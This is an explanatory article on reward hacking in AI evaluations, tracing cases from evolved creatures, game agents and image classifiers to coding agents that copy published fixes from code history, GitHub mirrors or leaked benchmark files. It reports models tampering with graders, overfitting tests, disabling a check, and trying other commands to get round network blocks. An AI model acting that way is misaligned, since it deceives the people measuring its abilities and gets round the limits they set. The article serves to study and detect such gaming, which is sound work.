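# Reward hacking in AI evaluations: the recorded cases, why they are missed at first, and what they mean for reported capability gains

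## What an evaluation measures and what counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure in a way its designer did not intend, without doing the intended task. A single instance is called a hack. In artificial intelligence, the measure is often an evaluation, which is a set of tasks and a method for scoring the results. Developers and outside testers use evaluations to find out what a system can do. A language model asked to fix a bug may find the published fix online and copy it. A model asked to speed up a program may instead interfere with the clock used to time it. Both models get a better score without showing the skill the testers wanted to measure.

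Hacks are possible because evaluations measure proxies, such as tests passed, seconds elapsed or a judge's rating, in place of what people actually want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives some common examples: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. People use proxies because they usually track the real aim, but a single small bug can show where the two differ.

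### One bug, from report to published score

Django, an open-source Python framework for building websites, used to accept usernames that end in a line break. Grosse reported the bug in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* and traced it to the dollar sign at the end of the pattern Django used to check usernames. In Python, a dollar sign matches the end of the text, but it also allows one line break there. Django's developers replaced it in both affected checks with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.

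The bug report later became a task in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). This benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that different testers can share, consists of 2,294 problems that the developers of 12 Python projects had already solved. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as a cleaner set, SWE-bench Verified. The username bug is one of the examples in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

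The evaluation starts when a tester gives an agent the issue (the text of the bug report) and Django's code as it stood before the repair. An agent is a language model that works in many steps with tools such as a terminal, files or web search. Even at this stage, the score can fail to reflect the agent's ability, because the issue may leave out something the tests require. In a task from another project, pylint, the tests load a function named `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name, so an agent that fixes the problem properly and calls its function something else fails.

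The agent works inside a harness, the software that runs the evaluation and provides the environment, tools, network access and grader. Changing the harness can change the same model's score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page covers the 484 of 500 tasks that the research group could run reliably on its own machines, and the group substantially upgraded its agent software in February 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, used to run the benchmark with internet access while other testers ran it without. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its staff discovered the mismatch by reading other groups' transcripts, the full logs of an agent's steps, tool calls and outputs in one run. The difference is large for the username task, because an agent with internet access can download the current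 version of Django, which already contains the `\Z`. A sealed harness is one from which testers have removed known routes to the answer, such as later code history and the open internet.

When the agent stops, a grader turns its work into a score. Graders can be test suites, scripts, timers, humans or other models. SWE-bench uses two groups of tests that the agent does not see. One group fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other, with a median of 51 tests per task, checks that other features still work. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

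Tests can try only so many usernames, so a patch that rejected only those names would get full marks without fixing the bug. Even a patch that passes without such a trick may fall short of what a working programmer would accept. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, hired four maintainers of three of the projects to review patches the grader had marked correct. The maintainers would have rejected many of these patches.

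The results are then averaged into the benchmark's score, the percentage of tasks resolved. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent; by February 2026 the best published result was 80.9 percent. This average doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75 percent of its tries. It has a 42 percent chance of passing three times out of three and, by the same arithmetic, a 98 percent chance of passing at least once in three. A tester could publish either number. Chance in the selection of tasks also affects the score, by about two points either way for 500 tasks and a score near 80 percent.

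The last step is the claim, usually that the model has become better at software engineering. This step needs what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing the test is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. About 53 percent of the articles offered any evidence of it, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Wording alone can make a claim too broad. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman) gives the example of people who claim "mathematical reasoning" when the benchmark measured accuracy at answering maths problems.

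### Two kinds of hack, and whose intent decides

Most of the gaps above can arise without any misbehaviour by the agent. Reward hacking occurs when the agent finds a gap and exploits it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, defines it as "pursuing the measured score without doing the intended engineering work". Behaviour must meet both parts of this definition to count. During a flight-booking test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for, but the grader failed it. This was not reward hacking, even though the route was unintended, because the agent did the job and lost the points.

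In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating for CAISI and name two kinds. By their definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement".

Solution contamination occurs when an agent obtains information that improperly reveals the solution. CAISI also asks whether the information would be available in the real setting that the evaluation imitates. A programmer fixing Django's username bug for the first time, for example, could not have copied the fix from a later version of Django. In answer retrieval, the agent finds such an existing solution during the run instead of working it out. The solution can also leak from sources other than the internet, as when CAISI left the secret string that solved a security puzzle in a configuration file and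 agents found it.

Grader gaming means that the agent produces something that scores highly without fulfilling the purpose of the task. It includes grader tampering and test overfitting. Grader tampering is changing or deceiving the scoring process. Test overfitting is producing work that passes the particular checks but fails as a general solution, like the patch that rejects only the usernames in the tests. CAISI found a case of test overfitting in which OpenAI's o4-mini was given a bug that made an internal check fail under certain conditions, and the model disabled the check. Evaluators can look for test overfitting by running held-out tests, which the agent never sees, to find out whether its solution works beyond the visible tests.

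*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the subject differently, separating flawed rewards, where the agent follows the scoring rules to a result nobody wanted, from loose environments, where it bypasses the challenge through a bug or an omission. This helps whoever has to repair the test, because it shows whether to fix the scoring or the environment. But the scoring rules and the environment together make up the task, and the paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. CAISI's division depends on whether the agent exploited the answer or the grader, which a reader of the transcript can usually see.

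CAISI counts a workaround as cheating even if nobody told the model not to use it, at least where the score is concerned. NIST, the standards institute to which CAISI belongs, says in its background page on the subject that the test is what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model broke a written rule or understood what the evaluators wanted. If an agent gets round the task, its result no longer predicts how it will do on similar work elsewhere, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. Comparisons between models also become less reliable, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions ends up ranked below one that doesn't.

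CAISI's records support judging reward hacking by the evaluator's intent. Its instructions for Cybench, a set of security puzzles, did not forbid looking up published walkthroughs, and some models did so. Strictly speaking, they broke no rule, but their passes were worthless as evidence of hacking skill. The weakness of this criterion is that evaluators do not always know their own intent or write it down. On another security benchmark, CAISI forbade models to look up further details of a vulnerability, and only later clarified that they could download the affected program's source code, since a human researcher would routinely do that.

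The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies more on rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action, outside the task's scope or prohibited by the rules, taken to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI does not require deceptive intent either. Both AISI and *OWE-Bench* count failed attempts. METR went further in one case and counted agents that tried to read an answer file that did not exist. A failed attempt is evidence about the model's behaviour but does not affect the score, so the rate of attempted hacks and the rate of successful ones measure different things, even when both are called the "cheating rate".

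The word "reward" is also slightly inaccurate. It comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model's attempts earn a numerical reward and whatever earned it becomes more likely in future. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which documents hacks by OpenAI's o3 and other models, keeps the term because everybody uses it, but notes that the model receives no reward for its evaluation score. METR takes a hack in an evaluation as evidence that the model learned to cheat for reward in training and carried the habit over to tests that resemble its training tasks. This is an inference, since outsiders rarely see the training, but it is plausible and matters for predicting what the model will do next. The hacked score is wrong whether or not METR is right about the cause.

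### Wrong scores that are not hacks

Benchmarks contain unintentional bugs that can make scores too low or too high. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them (about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the full 500). Most of the faults made scores too low because the tests required one particular way of writing the fix or features that the issue didn't mention. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a successor benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, some of them because the tests checked too little. An agent that sincerely attempts a fix but writes only half of it can pass such tests without exploiting anything.

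A model may also have memorised the answer. Given only the ID number of the username task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited the gist of the bug report and the exact change to the code, down to the line numbers. Both were evidently in its training data. CAISI distinguishes this from solution contamination, which happens during the run and can happen even on a benchmark newer than the model. If an agent downloads the fix, the download appears in its transcript, where a monitor (a model or program that reads transcripts and flags suspected hacks) may spot it. When a model types in the fix from memory, the transcript contains no download, and a sealed harness does not prevent this.

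The people who publish a score can also inflate it by choosing which results to report. Jimenez and colleagues ran each model with three different limits on how much code it could read, and reported the best of the three results. Claude 2 scored 1.96, 1.87 and 1.22 percent. They disclosed this choice, and its effect was small. A developer who tried twenty configurations and published only the best result, without saying so, would have an inflated score even though the model had not cheated.

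In practice these borders blur, for example when an agent looks up a related problem that someone has already solved. Suppose the agent with the username bug reads Python's manual on the dollar sign. Nobody would object; CAISI treats documentation and "cheat sheets" as legitimate on its security tasks, and *OWE-Bench* allows agents to reuse public methods and code. Suppose it then finds that another web framework had the same bug years earlier, and copies that repair. A human programmer might well do the same, yet the agent has worked out very little for itself. In a real case recorded by CAISI, Claude Opus 4 searched a project's history and read later changes related to its bug, though never the actual fix. No programmer at the time could have read those changes. CAISI still left the episode out of its count of successful cheating, but a stricter evaluator could reasonably have included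 it. *OWE-Bench* also lists eleven borderline cases separately and does not count them.

### Pass rate and solve rate

Once an evaluator has decided which runs were hacks, the bookkeeping is simple. The pass rate is the share of attempts the grader accepts, hacked or not. The solve rate is the share of attempts accepted with no hack found. So:

**pass rate = solve rate + (hacked passes ÷ attempts)**

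If the grader accepts 60 of 100 attempts and a review of the transcripts finds that 20 of those 60 were hacks, the pass rate is 60 percent and the solve rate is 40 percent. Successful hacks are a fifth of all attempts but a third of all passes, and a careless reader can easily confuse the two fractions. Both fractions leave out hacks that the grader rejected. The evaluator still has to choose how to score the 20 that succeeded.

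The solve rate counts every pass in which reviewers found no hack, so it includes any hacks they missed. If they missed five more, the true solve rate is 35 percent. The solve rate also includes memorised answers and lucky passes on weak tests. CAISI publishes hacked passes as a share of all logged attempts, the last term of the identity, and gives these rates as lower bounds because reviewers may have missed some hacks. The rates are 0.3 percent on Cybench and 4.8 percent on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to attack a server through one particular flaw and some instead flooded it until it crashed.

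## Early cases in simulated robots, evolved programs and image classifiers

Reward hacking is older than language models. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to breed simulated creatures that could walk. He used digital evolution, in which a program generates many candidate designs, scores each one with a formula called the fitness function, and copies the best with random changes, generation after generation. Sims scored the creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or a snake-like crawl. Instead, tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep their speed up. To stop this, Sims made each creature settle before the scoring began.

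*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this story and others from the researchers involved. Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that could jump, and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. Some scores came out nearly ten times better, which on the numbers alone looked like a large improvement in jumping. But when Krcah watched these creatures, each was a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole, the block being measured, into the air.

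Evolution can also be used to repair software. GenProg evolves changes to a faulty program's code, and its fitness function is the number of tests the changed program passes. In one experiment the tests compared a program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations many perfect scores appeared at once. The researchers read the winning programs and found them still broken. In a case of grader tampering, one candidate had deleted the files containing the correct output, so the test had nothing to compare against and gave full marks to every candidate, including those that had not touched the files. GenProg also produced a case of test overfitting. When it was used to repair a faulty sorting program, it made the program return an empty list every time, because the tests checked only that the output was in order.

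Researchers sometimes noticed a hack because the search succeeded so quickly. In 1997 Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller for the cable that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. He found no fault in the algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator. Some controllers applied forces too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a landing with no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

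A result that looks too good can still be genuine. Hodjat's system solved a signal-routing problem with fewer rules than seemed possible. The experimenters suspected a bug, so they tested the solution on every possible input, and it was correct every time. The system needed fewer rules because it exploited the order in which the software evaluated them.

### Games and a simulated claw

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case, a system that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect racing ability and included the game in an internal benchmark. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly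 knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the system raced better than a person, but a few seconds of video are enough to show that it didn't.

The gain was much larger on the Atari game Q\*bert, where a team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player that raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million, according to Lehman and colleagues. The player had found a series of moves that completed the first level without advancing to the next, after which the platforms blinked and the points kept coming. Whether this is a hack depends on what the score is supposed to measure. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), written at the AI company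 DeepMind, points out that researchers who use Atari games to test learning algorithms want to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given score, so for them a loophole is a good sign. The score of nearly a million was evidence of that ability, but very poor evidence that the system could play Q\*bert as the game's designers intended.

These systems could not know what their designers intended. METR points out that the CoastRunners system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was reward hacking. Current language models can often tell when they are reward hacking.

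In another case, the hack fooled the human evaluators. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a project with DeepMind, describes a way to train systems on goals that are hard to write as a formula. A person watches two short clips and picks the one closer to the goal. The software works out a reward function that best explains these choices, and the system trains on it. A simulated robot learned a backflip this way from about 900 judgements, which took less than an hour of the evaluator's time. But when the task was to grasp an object, evaluators judged the grasp from a single camera angle. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

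### Classifiers with ordinary test scores

An image classifier takes a picture and returns only a label or a probability, so a right answer looks the same even when the classifier reached it for a bad reason.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested it on scans of other patients from both places and on scans from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

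| Test scans | Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | Neural network | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | Neural network | 0.805 |
| NIH only | Neural network | 0.733 |
| Indiana | Neural network | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | Hospital alone, ignoring the image | 0.861 |

The network did better on the two hospitals' scans combined than on either hospital's alone because 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai scans were labelled as showing pneumonia, against 1.2 percent at NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91 percent of the pneumonia scans, and NIH about 80 percent of the scans without it. In a random pair of one scan with pneumonia and one without, the pneumonia scan comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH about 73 percent of the time. Ranking scans by hospital alone, without examining the lungs, gets all of these pairs right. About another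 25 percent of pairs come from the same hospital and count as half right because the ranking is a tie. This gives a total score of about 0.86.

The network could use this shortcut because the images contained clues to where they came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens would probably not have removed the shortcut, since most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source.

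Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by drawing samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varying how common pneumonia was in each, while keeping the overall rate at 5 percent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on its home hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent for Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent for NIH, the home score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This is stronger evidence than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could also have come from differences in the hospitals' patients or in how they labelled scans. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia scans, so its scores are imprecise.

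The problem can be even worse when the images for each diagnosis come from a different source. Imaging Technology News reported on researchers who recreated the approach of published COVID-19 studies, in which all the positive X-rays came from one dataset and all the negative ones from another. A model trained on such data can get every answer right by recognising which dataset an X-ray came from.

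Rogero counts the pneumonia network as a case of reward hacking, arguing that a proxy can be hacked without reinforcement learning. This stretches the term a little, because a classifier takes no actions and so cannot search for a loophole. Training strengthened whatever predicted the labels, and the hospital an image came from predicted them well. Still, the network's score of 0.931 would have misled anyone who relied on it, just as the boat's score would have.

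The other classifier, which used an older method called Fisher vectors, learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared it with a deep neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object to identify. The two were almost level on horses. The Fisher vector system had an average precision (a measure of how well a system ranks pictures of horses above other pictures) of 80.45 percent, and the network had 81.60 percent. The Fisher vector system was well behind across all 20 categories, at 59.99 percent against 72.12, so horses looked like one of its strengths.

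To see which parts of an image each system relied on, the researchers divided its output score among the pixels and drew the result as a heatmap. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The older system's was strongest in the lower left corner, over a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up. When the researchers edited out the tag, the system no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the system classified the picture as a horse.

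Testing on new images did not expose either shortcut as long as those images came from the same places as the training images. The new X-rays still showed which hospital they came from, and the new horse pictures still had their tags. Researchers found the X-ray shortcut by testing on data from other hospitals, and the horse shortcut by examining which parts of the image the system used. Checking heatmaps of those parts by eye was not always enough. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed that their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges of images to make them square, until a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

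Some hacks by game-playing and evolved networks were just as hard to detect from the score. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a neural network that played Atari pinball, a game on which such networks had beaten human players. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, and when the researchers inspected the games, they saw the network nudging the table to roll the ball back and forth over a scoring switch. In an experiment recounted by Lehman and colleagues, evolved networks were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. They scored well with almost no internal connections, which made the researchers look more closely. Edible and poisonous food always alternated, so the networks could succeed by switching their answer each time.

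### How the collections were made

DeepMind's 2020 collection contained around 60 examples of specification gaming, a term close in meaning to reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues assembled it from existing lists and examples sent in by other AI researchers. The collection included the boat, the claw and a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The arm's reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so the arm flipped the brick over instead of stacking it.

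Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes by writing to digital-evolution mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Both steps favour conspicuous hacks, because somebody had to notice a case, work out what had happened and think it worth passing on. A robot arm flipping a brick makes a good story and is easy to understand from a video, but a horse classifier with a respectable score would not reach such a list unless somebody had first checked which image features it relied on.

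For the same reason, neither collection can show how common reward hacking was. They don't count the experiments that went as planned, and they can't include hacks that nobody noticed. Many noticed hacks are missing too. Lehman and colleagues say researchers usually treated these surprises as a nuisance and just fixed the bug, and most of the stories spread only by word of mouth.

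## Finding the published answer instead of solving the task

The boat in CoastRunners and the pneumonia network could exploit only what their designers gave them. An agent with a terminal and an internet connection can also search for the answer, and someone has already published the answers to many coding benchmarks.

Answers leak because SWE-bench and related benchmarks reuse repairs that developers have already made. This gives testers many realistic problems with ready-made graders, but it also means that a correct answer to every task drawn from a public project is public too. The repair is in the project's code history, on the website that hosts the code, in later releases, and in any copies of these.

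SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, also takes its tasks from the history of real projects. OpenAI at first encouraged other developers to switch to it, and the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Several groups have since found agents copying existing fixes on this benchmark.

### Later commits in the code history

Most software projects track their code with git, a program that stores each change as a "commit" with a short description. To set up a task, a tester copies the project and restores its files to the commit before the fix. The later commits stay in the copy unless the tester deletes them. An agent can search their descriptions for words from the bug report, find the fix and display the lines that changed.

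According to NIST, users of SWE-bench Verified noticed in 2025 that agents were finding the published answers in later commits. NIST also notes that the benchmark's maintainers publish transcripts for leaderboard entries, so outsiders could check how far the loophole had affected earlier results. The maintainers removed the later commits from the task environments, but testers who had already downloaded the old environments could keep using them.

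This happened with IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of openly released coding models. Its developer first reported 81.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which would have put a 40-billion-parameter model in first place, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9. According to *IQuest-Coder-V1*, an online review of the models, the developer had used outdated environments that exposed future commits. The developer reran the benchmark in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2 percent. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower figure, which in its comparison is level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, behind four other commercial models, and ahead of every other open model listed.

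According to a figure that has circulated online, 24.4 percent of the original runs copied the answer from the history. That would be about 122 of the 500 tasks, yet the score fell by only 5.2 points, or 26 tasks. Both numbers can be right if the model could solve most of those tasks without help. In some runs, the model may also have opened the history and found nothing useful. Reading old commits is not a hack in itself, since programmers do it to find out why the code looks the way it does. When Superconductor, a software company, cleaned up its own benchmark, it deliberately let agents keep the history from before each task.

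Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, looked for the same behaviour on SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve classed more than 12 percent of the Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 runs it reviewed as cheating. A conference summary by AI Engineer (2026) gives 25 percent for Opus 4.6, 18 percent for Opus 4.7, about 1 percent for Gemini models and zero for OpenAI's GPT models. The higher Claude figures are probably shares of passes, while the 12 percent is a share of all runs. If an agent passes half its runs, copying in 12 percent of runs can account for nearly a quarter of its passes.

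Poolside, a company that trains coding models, ran into the loophole during training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, reports that a reinforcement-learning run for the company's Laguna M.1 model gained 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. Its score of about 64 percent was enough for first place on the leaderboard, above much bigger and more mature models. But the model made no such jump on other benchmarks, where it should also have improved if it had really become so much better at programming.

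The staff found that the agent was searching the commit history for the answer. In one transcript it searched the commit descriptions for the name of a function in its task, said it had found "exactly what we need", and displayed the complete repair. An agent rewarded for passing the tests gets the same reward whether it wrote the repair or copied it, so Adams and colleagues argue that training must consider how the agent got its result. They found the same fault in another benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, and in the build files (though not the published environments) of a third, SWE-PolyBench. SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, had a milder form of the fault because its makers had removed other branches of the code but left version labels that could lead to later commits.

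### Public repositories, package archives and mirrors

Even with the later commits deleted, an agent at Poolside still looked for the published answer during a run on SWE-bench Verified. It tried to download a fresh copy of Django from GitHub, the site that hosts Django's public code, so that it could search that copy's history, but the download failed.

Poolside then tried blocking GitHub, which was awkward because the harness needed the site to install software and agents had legitimate reasons to read other projects' code there. The block worked against direct searches for repairs on the SWE-bench family, but agents then tried web archives, Bitbucket (another code-hosting site), and package registries, from which programmers install finished software. Some of these attempts failed. According to Rogero, when developers of the Qwen models blocked certain GitHub actions, agents also tried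 to get around the block with other commands.

Copies of the answers are common. *AgentSeal*, an audit of all 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, found signs of public copies for 234, with links to evidence on GitHub for 228. It could not date these copies, and finding a copy does not show that any agent used it. But if a tester blocks only the original repository, an agent still has many other places to look for the answer.

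Even a benchmark that doesn't reuse old repairs can have answers online. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of tasks that agents carry out in a terminal, and its makers did not take them directly from public repositories. One task asks the agent to extract the moves from a video of someone playing the text adventure Zork. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 looked for a written list of the moves on a website for speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible. Testers can't disconnect the agent from the internet, because it needs to download the video. Adams and colleagues conclude that as long as agents have network access, there will be leaked solutions for them to find.

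### Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8

None of this shows how much the lookups add to a score. In June 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own coding model, Composer 2.5, published an attempt to measure that. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes two experiments: an audit of transcripts and a second run of the benchmarks in a sealed harness.

For the audit, Cursor built an agent to read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro at its "Max" setting and decide whether Opus had retrieved the known answer or worked one out. The agent saw the problem statement and every step, but not whether the run had passed, so the outcome could not influence its verdict. It judged that Opus had retrieved the answer in 63 percent of the successful runs. In 57 percent of the transcripts, Opus found the fix or the fixed file on the public web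 and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 percent, it took the fix from the code history.

Some agents also found the hidden tests. One came across a copy of a SWE-bench page that showed the tests and the correct patch. Another obtained the hidden test files and wrote the exact error message the tests checked for into its code, so in this case answer retrieval led to test overfitting.

An agent can also find hints that an answer exists. One SWE-bench Multilingual task used a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked properly. The agent inferred that the bug had already been fixed and began searching for the fix.

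For the second experiment, Cursor replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked internet access except to approved package registries. The table compares the pass rates, in percent, in the two harnesses.

| Benchmark | Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Sealed harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 |
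| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 |

GPT models generally lost less than the newest Claude models or Composer, and Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark. Sealing the harness also changed the models' ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored almost three points higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard harness but more than four points lower in the sealed one, which blocked access to the answers.

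Opus 4.8 probably often copied repairs it could have written itself. It passed 87 percent of its attempts before the harness was sealed. If 63 percent of those passes were retrieved, as the audit indicates, then retrieved passes made up about 55 percent of all attempts, and the model solved only about 32 percent itself. Yet it passed 73 percent in the sealed harness. The drop of 14 points is about a quarter of the 55 points that came from retrieval, so Opus apparently managed without the published answer on the other three quarters. The 32 percent solve rate is therefore a poor estimate of what Opus can do, because it counts every task on which the model copied as one it could not solve.

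The sealed score has errors in both directions. Removing internet access lowers it, because the agent can't read documentation that a programmer would normally use. Other gaps may raise it, since a package registry may offer a later release of the project the agent is repairing, or the model may remember the repair from training. Jain describes the network restriction as a best-effort control. Other testers seal their harnesses differently. Epoch AI gives agents no network access on SWE-bench Verified and deletes all history after the date of the bug report. For SWE-Bench Pro, Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the history and blocking GitHub's addresses, and warns that other copies of the benchmark may still lack these protections.

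Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a model, Composer, that competes with the others it tested, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Composer had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain says Cursor doesn't consider its standard score there reliable. Cursor would be unlikely to publish that if it were trying to flatter its own product. Jain reports no error rate for the auditor, but the drops come from rerunning the tests, so they don't depend on the auditor's judgement.

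The exact numbers may not carry over to other harnesses. Cursor used copies of SWE-bench made before the maintainers removed the later commits, and Jain notes that the gaps depend on the prompts. Datacurve caught Opus 4.6 reading the history in more than 12 percent of reviewed runs, yet its score fell by less than a point under Cursor's seal. Perhaps the model mainly copied fixes it could have written itself, or perhaps Datacurve's setup made it more likely to look. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

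### Benchmark files online

Benchmarks made of questions and answers can leak more directly, because the file containing both may be on the web. Many researchers share such files on Hugging Face, a site for datasets and models. A dataset's owner can restrict access, but anyone who gets access can upload an open copy.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, measured how often this affects agents that search the web. They ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on three benchmarks and logged every source the agents retrieved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, each agent retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark for about 3.4 percent of the questions. In one transcript, the agent calculated its own answer, then found a different one in the dataset and gave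 that instead.

The agents scored higher on these questions than on the rest, but the questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15 percent. NIST's background page on cheating mentions this result but leaves out that it applies only to the leaked questions, which makes the effect sound far larger than it was. A fall of 15 points on 3.4 percent of the questions lowers the overall score by about half a point.

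Half a point can still matter near the top of a leaderboard, and Hugging Face was not the only source of answers. When Han and colleagues excluded web pages published after each benchmark's release, agents scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, than agents with unrestricted search. Later copies and discussions of the questions may have helped the unrestricted agents, although the date filter was imperfect. Scores on the third benchmark, the science test GPQA, barely changed even when agents had no web search, so published answers added little to those scores. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

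Han and colleagues identified leaks by looking for copies on Hugging Face, which misses exam-preparation sites and forums. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more widely in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, testing mainly one agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older and widely copied set, the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer for about 24 percent of the questions. On the newer MedXpertQA, the share was about 1 percent. In a smaller check, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited such pages for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another old set.

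Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4 percent, but this estimate is weaker than their counts. It matches a comparison on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8 percent overall and 20.8 percent on the questions for which its searches had turned up no suspicious web address. But the agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which could add two points at most. The rest of the difference may come from chance or from one group of questions being easier. On MedMCQA, the agent did better on the questions with no suspicious address (90.2 percent, against 87.3 overall), even though many answers had leaked. It probably searched longest on the questions it found hardest. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by blocking a source and repeating the same questions.

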